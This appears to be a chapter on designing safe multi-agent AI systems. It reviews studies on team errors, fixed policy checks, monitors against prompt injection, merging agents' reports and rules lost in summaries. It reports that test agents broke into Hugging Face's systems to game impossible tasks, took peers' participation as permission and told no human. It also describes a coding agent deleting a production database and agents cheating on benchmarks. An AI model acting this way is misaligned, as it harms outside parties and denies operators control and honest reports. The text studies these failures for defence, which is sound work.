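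Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychological studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. According to another model's review of the agents' transcripts, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. The table shows how much several changes increased the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models, and how much of each gain these three behaviours account for statistically.

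| Change from the ordinary team | Gain, percentage points | Share of gain accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and was allowed to change any file. The safety document was the manager's written statement of what the system had to achieve. It apparently worked by making each programmer more cautious, and it did not lead to more checking. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy across the two software tasks, while the lead alone had uneven effects. The group chat's average gain was not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when they were instructed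 to look for safety problems.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker for the recommender, where checking and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. "Safer" also has a narrow meaning in the sepsis task, since catching more cases meant spending more money. These teams divided up work rather than voting, so the study doesn't show how often a panel's verdict would be wrong.

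It applies more directly to systems like the one Malik describes, in which separate agents handle the stages of an incident. If they all approve the repair, each may be approving only its own part. The designer should assign one agent to check the whole plan, and confirm from the logs that it ran the check.

### When agents agree on something forbidden

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part.

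Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. Some acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent treated its peers' participation as permission. But none of the agents had the right to enter Hugging Face's systems, so even 700 of them together could not give another agent permission to do so.

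The agents had something like a procedure for consent. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Under Tillmann's weaker definition of consensus, that silence would count as agreement.

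METR found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it. Some agents raised their concerns with the board instead, as if it had authority over them. Much of the agents' effort also rested on a shared, mistaken belief that an automatic grader would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI was not running such a check.

It is hard to tell how much the agents influenced each other. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Those that found it may therefore have been more willing than most to follow others who were cheating. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were also copies of one internal research model. METR had to rely on AI agents to read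 most of the roughly 1,300 long transcripts, and it expects that some of their errors remain. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can agree on an action they know is forbidden, but not how often ordinary business agents would join such a project.

The safe policy for a system that acts on agreement is to treat another agent's approval only as information about that agent's judgment. Permission has to come from the operator, through a channel the agents cannot write to.

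### What to test before deployment

Anderson reports that the safety evaluations developers publish with new models rarely test groups of agents, so a designer can't rely on them here. The designer can instead adapt the experiments above to test the complete system, with its actual models and instructions, in a copy of the working environment where actions have no real effects.

| What to plant | What to compare it with | What to count |
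|---|---|---|
| An agent that always votes wrongly, then one that does so only on chosen cases | The normal panel | Wrong actions and deferrals |
| An agent that stops answering or never agrees | The normal panel | Delays and cases sent to a person |
| A source that lies, at several rates | The same source telling the truth | Wrong decisions and honest sources ignored |
| A wrong answer backed by a majority, a senior title or a confident tone | The same evidence with none of these | Decisions that change |
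| A fault that appears only when the whole plan runs | One agent doing the whole job | Whether any agent runs the plan, notices the fault and acts on it |
| A task that only a forbidden action can complete, with other agents urging it | The same task with nobody urging it | Attempts at the action and reports to a person |

The last test requires a working way for agents to contact a person. Few agents considered reporting the Hugging Face attack, and some of those saw no way to do so. Without such a channel, testers cannot find out whether agents would use one.

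The tests should also include ordinary cases and cases in which a lone dissenter is right. Otherwise a panel could pass by deferring every decision, or by ignoring any agent that disagrees with the rest.

A clean result is weaker evidence when testing with planted attacks than when testing with ordinary errors. If a panel handles enough randomly chosen router faults without a mistake, we can put an upper limit on its likely error rate. But an attacker can still look for an attack that the designer did not try, however many planted attacks the panel has survived.

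## Choosing what a fixed check should enforce

A panel that has passed every test can still agree on an action the operator has forbidden. A fixed check blocks such an action however many agents voted for it, because it does not take votes as input. The designer has to decide which rules to put into code and what should happen when the code goes wrong.

### How a check reaches a decision

The check takes the name of the operation, the details the agents filled in, and the current state of the company's records. It returns permission or a rejection with a reason, and it never calls a model.

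Suppose a shop lets its software issue refunds without a manager's approval within 30 days of delivery, up to $200 per order and never more than the customer paid. A panel agrees that a lamp arrived broken and requests a refund of $120. The customer paid $180 for the order and has already received $90 back for another item.

| Condition | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered no more than 30 days ago | 12 days ago | pass |
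| Total refunds at most $200 | $90 + $120 = $210 | fail |
| Total refunds at most the price paid | $210 against $180 | fail |

The software rejects the request and returns the reason, so the agents can ask for $90 instead.

The $200 limit has to apply to the total, because if it applied to each request, agents could refund $300 on a larger order in two payments of $150. The software also has to check a refund and record it in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could request the remaining $90 at the same moment, and both requests would pass if both checks read the records before either refund appeared there.

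### Silent violations in airline bookings

The airline experiment in *Reason Less, Verify More* used 50 simulated tasks. Without checks, 78 per cent of gpt-4o-mini's failures left the booking records wrong but produced no error message, so an operator reading the log would have seen nothing amiss. The four checks enforced these rules:

- a cancellation must meet the airline's conditions on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken;
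- a baggage change must charge the right price and may not remove bags;
- the number of passengers may not change;
- an agent must read a record before changing it.

In 250 runs, the checks raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and 750 runs with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The estimated chance of completing a task on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. In one task, the customer gave false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them, because the check used the booking record rather than the customer's story. The much stronger gpt-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes, and the same checks raised its success rate from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though nobody repeated that experiment.

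The paper also compares each blocked request with the task's reference solution, to see whether the block was right.

| Check | Requests blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 |

The paper credits nearly all of the 12-point gain to the cancellation check. That check did most of the correct blocking, and it was the only one whose removal from a slightly larger set lowered the success rate. But the rate fell by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim. Removing any other check raised success by 3 to 6 points. This is unsurprising for the baggage check, but success also rose by 4 points without the passenger check, which never blocked wrongly, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

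### When the check itself fails

If one of these checks crashed, the software logged the error and let the request through, which engineers call failing open. The stated reason is that a bug in a check should not block legitimate work. That is sensible in a simulation, where a wrong booking hurts nobody. In a real shop, an order with no delivery date might crash the check on the 30-day window, and failing open would then allow a refund for goods that are still in the warehouse. An attacker who discovered what crashes the check could crash it on purpose.

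The alternative is to fail closed, which means blocking the request and passing the case to a person. The choice depends on whether wrongly allowing an action or wrongly blocking it would do more harm, so it can differ from check to check. A check on erasing a router's only settings should fail closed. A check that limits how many alerts the system may send to an engineer should fail open, because a blocked alert could leave customers cut off, while an extra one does little harm.

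A check can also run normally but lack a fact it needs. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes two ways of writing a rule that give different results in this case. If the delivery date is missing, "Block unless the delivery was within 30 days" stops a refund, while "Block if the delivery was more than 30 days ago" lets it through. The two rules give the same result whenever the date is known, so a test on complete records would not reveal the difference.

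Sometimes the check works and has all the facts, but obeying the rule would be a disaster. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes the "break-the-glass" exceptions that hospitals use. A doctor may open an emergency patient's record without being that patient's usual physician, because a refusal could be fatal. The exception is itself a rule, and code can test whether the person using it is a doctor on duty, so it is different from failing open. An agent should not be able to trigger such an exception merely by describing a case as urgent.

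### Turning a written policy into checks

A programmer wrote the airline checks by hand. NOMOS, a system from the company Corners, produces checks from the policy document:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model reads the clauses five times and proposes rules, choosing each condition from a list for which programmers have already written the code.
3. A program compares each proposed rule with the available tools, and repairs or discards rules that could not work.
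4. The system keeps the rules that most of the five readings produced. From then on they run without a model.

The third step was essential because 29 of the 79 rules proposed for the airline had a structural fault. In a retail policy, the instruction to authenticate the customer before doing anything else became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have progressed.

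Such tests miss other faults. A telecoms policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model wrote this as a rule banning requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful conversations.

With a fairly small open-weight model as the agent, the checks reduced the share of its changes that broke the encoded rules from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent on the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent on the retail tasks. The checks blocked so many changes on the airline tasks that the agent made only 116, compared with 353 without them, but it still completed at least as many tasks.

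Yu and colleagues then compared the checks with a model that reads the whole dialogue before each change and judges whether the change complies with the policy.

| Airline tasks | Fixed checks | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Success on all five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Extra model calls in 250 conversations | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |

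Neither difference in success is statistically significant, and a comparison on 50 tasks could have missed a moderate advantage for either side. The comparison also omits how many violations the judge let through, the figure a safety-minded designer would most want. When a locally run model served as the judge, success on all five attempts dropped to 16 per cent, so the quality of this safeguard depends heavily on which model is the judge.

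The two safeguards make different kinds of mistakes. In a separate audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window, an error that correct code never makes. The compiled checks blocked cabin upgrades that the policy permits, because the compiler had attached a clause against modifying basic economy flights to a tool that changes both flights and cabins. A model might misread that clause occasionally, but the check blocked the upgrade every time.

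### Conditions that code can decide

Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, sorts safeguards on two scales. A policy can be concrete or fuzzy, and its enforcement can be hard, meaning that code guarantees the result, or soft, meaning that a model will probably comply. Code can enforce a ban on a list of words because the policy is concrete. A ban on hateful speech is fuzzy, so detecting violations takes a trained model that will sometimes be wrong. Soft enforcement may be the best available for a fuzzy policy.

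Using soft enforcement for a concrete policy is a mistake. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. An ordinary access rule could have prevented the deletion. Baracaldo argues from cases like this one and reports no experiment, but the airline results support the argument, since those agents broke a policy that was in their instructions.

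A practical test is whether the request and the company's records contain everything needed to apply the rule.

| Condition | Example | What code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Refunds on an order total at most $200 | Add up the recorded refunds |
| Permission | Only the repair system may restart routers | Verify the identity behind the request |
| Order of steps | A router passes its health test before returning to service | Look for the test result in the log |
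| Required approval | A manager approves larger refunds | Look for an approval that agents could not have written |
| Intent | The customer is trying to cheat | Send a customer's fourth claim in a month to a person |
| Fairness | The customer deserves an exception | Cap the value of exceptions |
| Harm that depends on context | An outage tonight would endanger patients | Require approval for any router that serves a hospital |

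In the last three rows, code enforces a substitute for the real condition. For example, the fourth claim may be honest, and a clinic missing from the list of hospitals gets no protection. Substitutes are still useful for deciding which cases need a person's judgement, as long as nobody treats them as a replacement for that judgement.

Concrete rules can also conflict. Baracaldo mentions an agent that may not send emails but must alert an emergency contact if a user is in danger of self-harm. Someone has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, because the check will apply whatever ranking it contains.

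### Following information from one agent to another

A check that looks at one request at a time can miss a violation that several agents produce together. Suppose one agent reads a supplier's document containing a planted instruction, a second reads confidential network settings, and a third emails a summary to the supplier. The third agent's request is an ordinary email to a known address, so the check may allow it.

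Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE for this problem. It records every message, tool request and result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action takes effect, the monitor follows the links backwards. The rule for the example is short:

block an action if it sends data outside the company **and** depends on untrusted content **and** depends on confidential data

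Dependence carries over from one step to the next. If the email depends on a summary and the summary depends on the supplier's document, then the email depends on the document, even if each agent has reworded the text.

One test used a team of GPT-4.1 agents that looked for evidence linking drugs to health outcomes. The rules required an agent to have approval for its current session before querying the official drug-label database. In 15 runs without the FORGE monitor, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. With the monitor, they still tried, but FORGE blocked every attempt, and the agents then requested approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without the monitor, and the average run took 67 seconds with it and 59 without. The monitor can check that an approval exists, but not whether anyone considered the request before approving it.

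FORGE formally guarantees that forbidden actions cannot run, provided that the policy is right, the monitor intercepts every relevant action, and its record of events and links is complete. If an agent opens its own network connection outside the software that FORGE monitors, the monitor cannot intercept it. The monitor also treats anything in an agent's message history as a possible influence, which is safe but can block actions that had nothing to do with the untrusted text.

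### Checks between agents with different owners

FORGE relies on one trusted operator to run the monitor. When a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent, neither company may want to trust the other to run it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated town where ten agents, all based on one Grok model, could work, talk and vote, but could also punch, intimidate, rob and burn.

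The team first compared refusing crimes with punishing them afterwards. Over five runs of each version, agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 when witnesses could report crimes for punishment, and 260 when a signed record of all actions proved every valid report. They committed none when the software refused requests to use the four crime tools, which was certain from the start because a refused request cannot become a crime.

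Punishment failed to stop repeat offences, even when crimes became easier to report and prove. At first agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. When they could report from anywhere, the signed record proved 92 per cent of reports, compared with 42 per cent for witnesses. Yet an agent that received a sanction typically committed its next crime within about an hour of game time. One agent, whose instructions encouraged physical confrontation, committed 86 per cent of the crimes. The others committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 with witnesses, so more reliable proof may have had some effect on agents without such instructions. It is therefore better to block a harmful action beforehand wherever code can recognise it, because a penalty may not deter an agent whose instructions reward the offence. The block also has to cover alternative harmful actions.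 In one run that allowed a limited number of intimidations, agents used them up and then started punching.

In the last experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the only check and kept the only log. While that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When the researchers had it cheat, its agents committed 71 crimes, and all 55 of its false accusations succeeded. When each organisation checked every action for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing.

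The researchers designed the shared-record system they tested, and they did not measure how much it hindered honest agents. They also did not test an obvious attack, in which a dishonest organisation rejects every valid action the others propose. This could have stopped the others from acting, because each action needed acceptance from every organisation except the one proposing it.

### The case against fixed checks

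Studies that recommend fixed checks also report much of the evidence against them. The first objection is that rules are incomplete. NOMOS proposed rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses it had no rule for. Nothing alerts the operator to a missing rule. An action can also comply with a rule but defeat its purpose. In a banking test where attackers planted instructions to make payments, the agent sent money in 8 of 288 cases to someone already in the account's history, which the rule allowed.

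The complaint about blocked work is more serious. Yu and colleagues also tested an assistant for the messaging service Slack, with a rule that it may act only on people, channels and links that the user has named. The rule cut successful attacks from 70.5 per cent to zero, but it also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent. A typical task was to summarise an article that a colleague had posted, and the check cannot distinguish a link in a colleague's message from one planted by an attacker. On travel bookings, where users usually name what they want, completion fell only from 75 to 70 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues report a similar trade-off across four kinds of office task with GPT-4o. Their rules cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent and completed tasks from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

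A rule about sources therefore interferes little with an agent's work when the target of an action comes from the user or a trusted record, but it may keep the agent from doing its job when that job is to act on what it reads. Refunds and router repairs are closer to the first case, because the order number or the alarm identifies the target.

Finally, somebody has to maintain the rules. A change to a tool can break a check that depends on it, and a change of policy can leave an outdated rule in force. NOMOS reduces the work of writing rules, but programmers still have to prepare the list of conditions for each new field. Checks can also be redundant. In the retail part of *Reason Less, Verify More*, the tools already refused forbidden changes, and the main effect of the extra checks was a bug that blocked corrected requests. A company that controls its own tools can often build the rule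 into them and avoid maintaining a separate check.

Before switching on a new or altered check, the operator can replay recorded requests through it and count its right and wrong blocks separately. The operator would then catch a baggage check whose blocks are wrong 40 times out of 42 before it affected any customers.

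## Passing the agents' findings to a fixed check

A fixed check on a refund for a broken lamp can read the price and delivery date from the shop's records. But it usually has only the agents' report that the lamp was broken, so it may approve the refund even if they are wrong. In some systems, a model supplies almost everything the check reads. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), for example, a model works through a written procedure, cites evidence and decides whether the conversation satisfies each step, and a program stores those verdicts as its own record.

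When several agents report on one case, their reports have to be merged into a single record before the check can run, and merging can leave out doubts that were in the reports.

### How a vote can turn doubt into a fact

*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, by Shan, Zhang and Liu of the University of Birmingham, follows one case through this step. How urgently a security team should fix a reported software weakness depends partly on whether attackers have a working exploit. Three agents, based on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models, read the same advisory and filled in a record with five fields. In the field for the exploit's maturity, two wrote "confirmed" and the third wrote "unknown", meaning the advisory did not settle the matter.

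A majority vote entered "confirmed" in the merged record, which didn't show that an agent had doubts, so the check ordered an immediate patch. Using the same agents' reports, policy and check, the team also tried a rule that enters "conflicting" whenever the agents differ. The policy could then lead to an immediate patch, an urgent patch or only monitoring, depending on the truth about the exploit, so the check abstained. This was correct because the case, a synthetic variant of a real advisory, contained conflicting evidence about the exploit.

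The vote failed because it treated "unknown" as an outvoted answer rather than as a warning about the evidence. On another advisory, the third agent might have overlooked a sentence that the other two read correctly. The majority would then be right, and abstaining would waste a person's time.

Restricting who may write to the record does not solve this problem. A restriction enforced in code blocked all 72 unauthorised writes that the team attempted, but the mistaken "confirmed" came from the one component that had permission to write.

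### Trying every way to complete the record

The Birmingham check can act on an incomplete record if the missing facts would make no difference. It works in four steps:

1. It separates the settled fields from those marked "unknown" or "conflicting".
2. It lists every way of filling the unresolved fields with permitted values.
3. It applies the policy to each completed record.
4. If they all lead to the same action, it authorises that action. Otherwise it abstains.

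Suppose an operator has this policy for a router that is losing traffic:

| Cause | Healthy spare? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Failing part | yes | take the router out of service |
| Neighbour's changed settings | yes | restore the settings |
| Failing part | no | call an engineer |
| Neighbour's changed settings | no | call an engineer |

If the agents disagree about the cause and there is a healthy spare, either of the first two rows could apply. They lead to different actions, so the check abstains. If there is no spare, both remaining rows lead to calling an engineer, so the check does that even though nobody knows the cause.

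The method treats all permitted values equally, so one far-fetched possibility can block an action. The threshold rules described earlier avoid this by using the agents' probabilities, but they don't guarantee that every listed possibility leads to the same action.

Marking a field "unknown" only helps if the check takes the mark into account. In a test of 48 cases, 24 of which lacked the evidence for a decision, a system that kept the marks but had no such check answered all 24. With the check, it abstained on those cases and answered the rest correctly.

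Shan and colleagues' experiment shows that a model needs to know the policy, but not that code applies a policy more accurately than a model does. They say in their abstract that executing the policy in code, instead of asking a model to apply it, raised the share of correct actions from 24.2 to 100 per cent. But the model that scored 24.2 per cent had not seen the policy, and it also scored 100 per cent when it received the full policy.

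### Why keeping disagreement never adds actions

The paper's main theorem compares merge rules before anyone runs them. Let *P* be the agents' reports, and let *C₁*(*P*) and *C₂*(*P*) be the completed records that remain possible after merge rules 1 and 2. Rule 2 keeps at least as much doubt as rule 1 if, whatever the agents report,

*C₁*(*P*) ⊆ *C₂*(*P*)

The theorem states that if the check authorises an action after rule 2, it also authorises that action after rule 1. This is because every record in *C₂*(*P*) must lead to an action for the check to authorise it after rule 2. Every record in *C₁*(*P*) is also in *C₂*(*P*), so it leads to that action too.

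Writing "conflicting" at every disagreement leaves at least as many possibilities as any other rule in the study, so a designer knows in advance that it will produce the fewest actions. The theorem does not establish how many of the lost actions would have been right, and it can't rank every pair of rules. For example, if the reports arrive in the order "confirmed", "confirmed", "unknown", a majority vote removes the doubt, while a rule that keeps only the last report preserves it. If they arrive as "unknown", "unknown", "confirmed", the opposite happens.

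### What the merge rules did in 36 cases

The team replayed the agents' recorded reports on 36 cases through each merge rule. In 12 cases the system should have abstained, so any action counted as a false authorization. The other 24 had a definite right action, and coverage is the share of those 24 on which the system acted.

| Merge rule | False authorizations, of 12 | Coverage | Correct decisions, of 36 |
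|---|---|---|---|
| Record every disagreement as a conflict | 0 | 0.708 | 29 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.833 | 30 |
| Use one chosen agent's report | 3 | 0.792 | 27 |
| Last report replaces the others | 2–4 | 0.792–0.917 | 27–29 |
| A definite value overrides "unknown" | 6 | 0.875 | 26 |

Majority voting made the most correct decisions, but its mistakes were worse. When the system recorded conflicts, all 17 of its actions were right, and its seven mistakes were all unnecessary abstentions. With majority voting, it took 21 actions. One was the false authorization described above, and the totals imply that another was the wrong action in a case with a definite answer. Majority voting therefore added two right actions and two wrong ones. If a reviewer always finds the right answer, recording conflicts was the better policy on these cases as long as one wrong action is worse than two reviews.

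When the last report replaced the others, the outcome could depend on which agent finished last. Seven of the 12 cases led to a false authorization under at least one order of arrival, but none did under all six. The rule in the table's last row gives the same result in any order, but it produced the most false authorizations because one agent's definite answer was accepted even when the other two had doubts.

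The sample is too small to estimate how often any of these rules would fail in practice. The difference in false authorizations between majority voting and recording conflicts is a single case, and 17 actions without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as 16 per cent. Shan and colleagues also derived the correct answers from the same policy that the check executes, so the test could not have revealed a fault in the policy.

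### Merging with a model or with scores

A developer could ask a language model to reconcile the reports, but its answer may vary from one run to the next. In *S-Bus* (2026), GPT-4o-mini merged each of 45 pairs of conflicting edits twice. In two-thirds of cases, less than 60 per cent of the words used in either merged version appeared in both. The facts probably varied less than the wording, since different words can carry the same meaning. But an operator who later has to explain a wrong action may still be unable to reproduce the merged record it was based on.

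Code can also weigh the claims by their evidence. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) give each claim a score that averages its recency, the strength of its evidence, and how often its source has been right in that field. A database record scores 0.90 for strength of evidence, a tool's output 0.85, and an agent's unsupported claim 0.30. The agent's stated confidence doesn't affect the score. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps both claims.

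If two claims are equally recent and their sources have equal records, a database entry scores (0.90 − 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.20 higher than an unsupported claim, so the system chooses the entry. The entry scores only 0.017 higher than a tool's output, so the system keeps both.

On 495 questions with competing answers from different sources, the usual rule of accepting the newest claim chose a wrong answer when a right one was available in 12.2 per cent of the cases it decided. Scoring reduced this to 3.9 per cent but cut the share of cases decided from 89 to 21 per cent. More than half of the decisions made by scoring were still wrong, nearly always because none of the competing claims was right.

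When Jlassi and colleagues' system cannot resolve a conflict between an old claim and a new one, it leaves the old claim active and stores the new one as pending. A check that reads only active claims would treat the old claim as undisputed, so the check must also read pending claims.

### When every agent reports the same false fact

If all three agents had written "confirmed" by mistake, every merge rule in the Birmingham study would have returned "confirmed" too. With no disagreement to preserve, the check would have triggered the patch. Agents can make the same mistake independently, as the measurements of shared error showed, or copy it from one another through a shared memory.

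Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested what happens once a false claim is in such a memory. Teams of six agents wrote claims about invented scenarios, a rule decided which claims to store, and another agent, the reader, answered questions from the memory alone. When the memory held one false claim and no competing true claim, the reader repeated the false one in 97 to 99 per cent of tests with each of four models. It had no other source, so it could at best have declined to answer. When the memory also held a true claim, the reader gave only the false answer in 15 per cent of tests.

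Filtering claims by the support they cite did little to keep false ones out. With Claude Opus 5 as the agents, a majority vote among cited sources admitted 67 per cent of false claims and 53 per cent of true ones. A rule that admitted only claims from sources labelled authoritative did better, admitting 12 per cent of false claims and 35 per cent of true ones, but it relied entirely on the label. The team reworded a false claim and gave it to an agent as a second source. The rule kept the copy out when it was labelled as coming from the web, but when it was labelled as coming from an official register, the reader repeated the false claim in 70 per cent of tests.

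Even a perfect record of which sources had copied others would not have been enough, because it stopped the copies but still let in false claims that two separate sources supported.

### Reading facts from the system of record

The check should instead read facts directly from the system of record, the database or device that the company treats as authoritative. An agent may supply the order number, but the check should use it to fetch the price, delivery date and earlier refunds itself. In the router case, the check can query the spare router's status and ignore what the agents say. For the software weakness, it could search a catalogue of known exploits, though a missing entry would not prove that no exploit exists.

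Palumbo and colleagues build most of the facts for their FORGE monitor this way. The requested operation comes from the intercepted request, the requester's identity from verified credentials, and the history from recorded events, so an agent can't gain permission by claiming to be a manager. But the monitor's guarantee covers only what follows from the facts it receives. In one test, some airline rules took the customer's reason for cancelling from the conversation. The monitor can establish that the customer gave that reason, but not that it is true. The researchers' rules for a shop used the payment method stored with the order, which doesn't depend on anyone's account.

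The system of record can be wrong too. If a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong house and marks it as delivered, every agent and check that reads that entry will share the error. For an expensive action, the check can require a second source that does not get its data from the first, such as the courier's photograph or the customer's signature.

Some facts, such as whether a lamp arrived broken, may not be in any database. If three agents judge from the customer's photographs that it did, the record should include who made the judgement and from what evidence, not just that the lamp was broken. The policy can then have different rules for judgements and recorded facts, such as a lower refund limit for judgements.

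### When the rules themselves get lost

Safety conditions on what agents may do can also lose their force as agents summarise their work, delegate tasks and pass messages. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In one of their examples, an agent is first told not to delete files outside one folder, but after a summary the instruction has become "clean up irrelevant files". In another, permission to inspect a system becomes permission to change it when one agent hands the task to the next.

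One proposal is to store each safety condition outside the agents' conversation, with a version number, a scope, an expiry date, a test that a program can run, and a digital signature that exposes later changes. Before a critical action, a check confirms that the agent is working from the current version, that its delegated authority covers the action, and that the action passes every test. The check then records the result.

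Most of the paper is argument. It proposes a definition of drift, a classification of drift into five kinds and a design for the signed state. It also sketches a proof that no critical action can bypass the conditions, but the proof assumes that every such action goes through the check and that the tests correctly capture its effects.

The evidence comes from replaying 4,979 recorded runs of agents that handled private information. Private data had leaked into the final answer in 27.2 per cent of runs and into messages between agents in 68.8 per cent. A filter on the final answer reduced leaks there to 2.9 per cent of runs but did not change the leaks in messages. Filtering the messages and shared memory as well reduced the share of runs with any leak from 68.9 to 5.7 per cent. This is good evidence for checking more than the final answer. However, the replay did not test delegation or trace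 whether a rule had weakened during a run, so it does not show that constraint drift caused the leaks. A replay also cannot show how agents would have reacted to the filters.

Other studies give direct evidence that summaries lose rules. When a session grows too long for a model to process, the software usually asks a model to summarise it and continues from the summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked for something that broke it. No model broke the rule while it was in view, but after a summary the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs. Among 81 summarised sessions studied more closely, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40 per cent of the 63 where it did not. Summarising increased violations of company-specific rules much more than violations of general safety norms,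 which models tend to follow without being told. In a separate test, violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the software did not summarise.

Stronger models also drop rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6 per cent of users' requirements for what to build, but 37 per cent of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a requirement from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The agents began cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules did not explain why they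 started.

Storing the rules separately helps preserve them when a conversation is summarised. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing without permission in 100 sessions before a summary, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 afterwards. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced this to 13. In a larger test, a small model read each user message and copied any lasting instructions into a separate list, which the software added to every summary. The list contained 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions, while ordinary summaries kept 1 to 12 per cent.

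The 13 sessions show that an agent may still ignore an instruction it can read. If the instruction is a condition that code can test, the system should store it where the fixed check will read it. In the email case, code can disable the delete tool until the user confirms through a channel that agents cannot write to. A summary then cannot remove the restriction. However, something still has to recognise the user's sentence as a restriction, and the small model missed 5 to 10 per cent of restrictions.

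## Deciding who may overrule whom

A panel and a fixed check that review the same action will sometimes disagree. The panel may approve taking a router out of service when the check finds no healthy spare, or it may reject a request as dangerous when the request breaks no rule. The designer has to decide beforehand which one can overrule the other.

### The possible orders of authority

Suppose one agent proposes actions, and a panel and a check each review every proposal. Of 1,100 proposals, 100 are harmful and 1,000 are harmless. On its own, the check would allow 10 of the harmful ones and block 50 of the harmless ones. The panel would allow 20 and block 100. If their mistakes are independent, the results depend on the order of authority:

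| Order of authority | Harmful actions taken | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents advise, the check decides | 10 | 50 |
| Both must approve | 2 | 145 |
| Agents may block but not release | 2 | 145 |
| Agents may override the check, but only to release | 28 | 5 |
| Agents may override the check in both directions | 20 | 100 |

Suppose an automated check misses 10 of 100 harmful actions, and the agents reviewing them miss a fifth, independently of the check. If both must approve an action, only the 2 harmful actions that both miss go ahead (100 × 0.1 × 0.2). If the agents may release what the check blocks, the 10 that the check misses go ahead along with 18 of the 90 it blocks, for a total of 28.

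The second and third orders give the same result as long as the panel always reaches a verdict. If the panel crashes or cannot agree, the action cannot go ahead when both the panel and the check must approve it, but the check's decision stands when the agents only have a veto.

The figure of 2 also depends on the mistakes being independent. If the check relies on facts that the agents reported, it will tend to miss the same cases they do, and the number could rise to 10. If the panel proposed the action, requiring the panel's approval adds nothing, because it has already approved the action.

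### Why a model's approval should not outrank a check

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues for one-way authority, in which a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval but never the reverse. The paper describes a system that improves the written instructions of other agents. One model proposes a change, fixed checks examine it, and a second model grades it. The checks and the grader must both approve (in the table's terms) before the change takes effect, and it stays only if the success rate on test cases does not fall.

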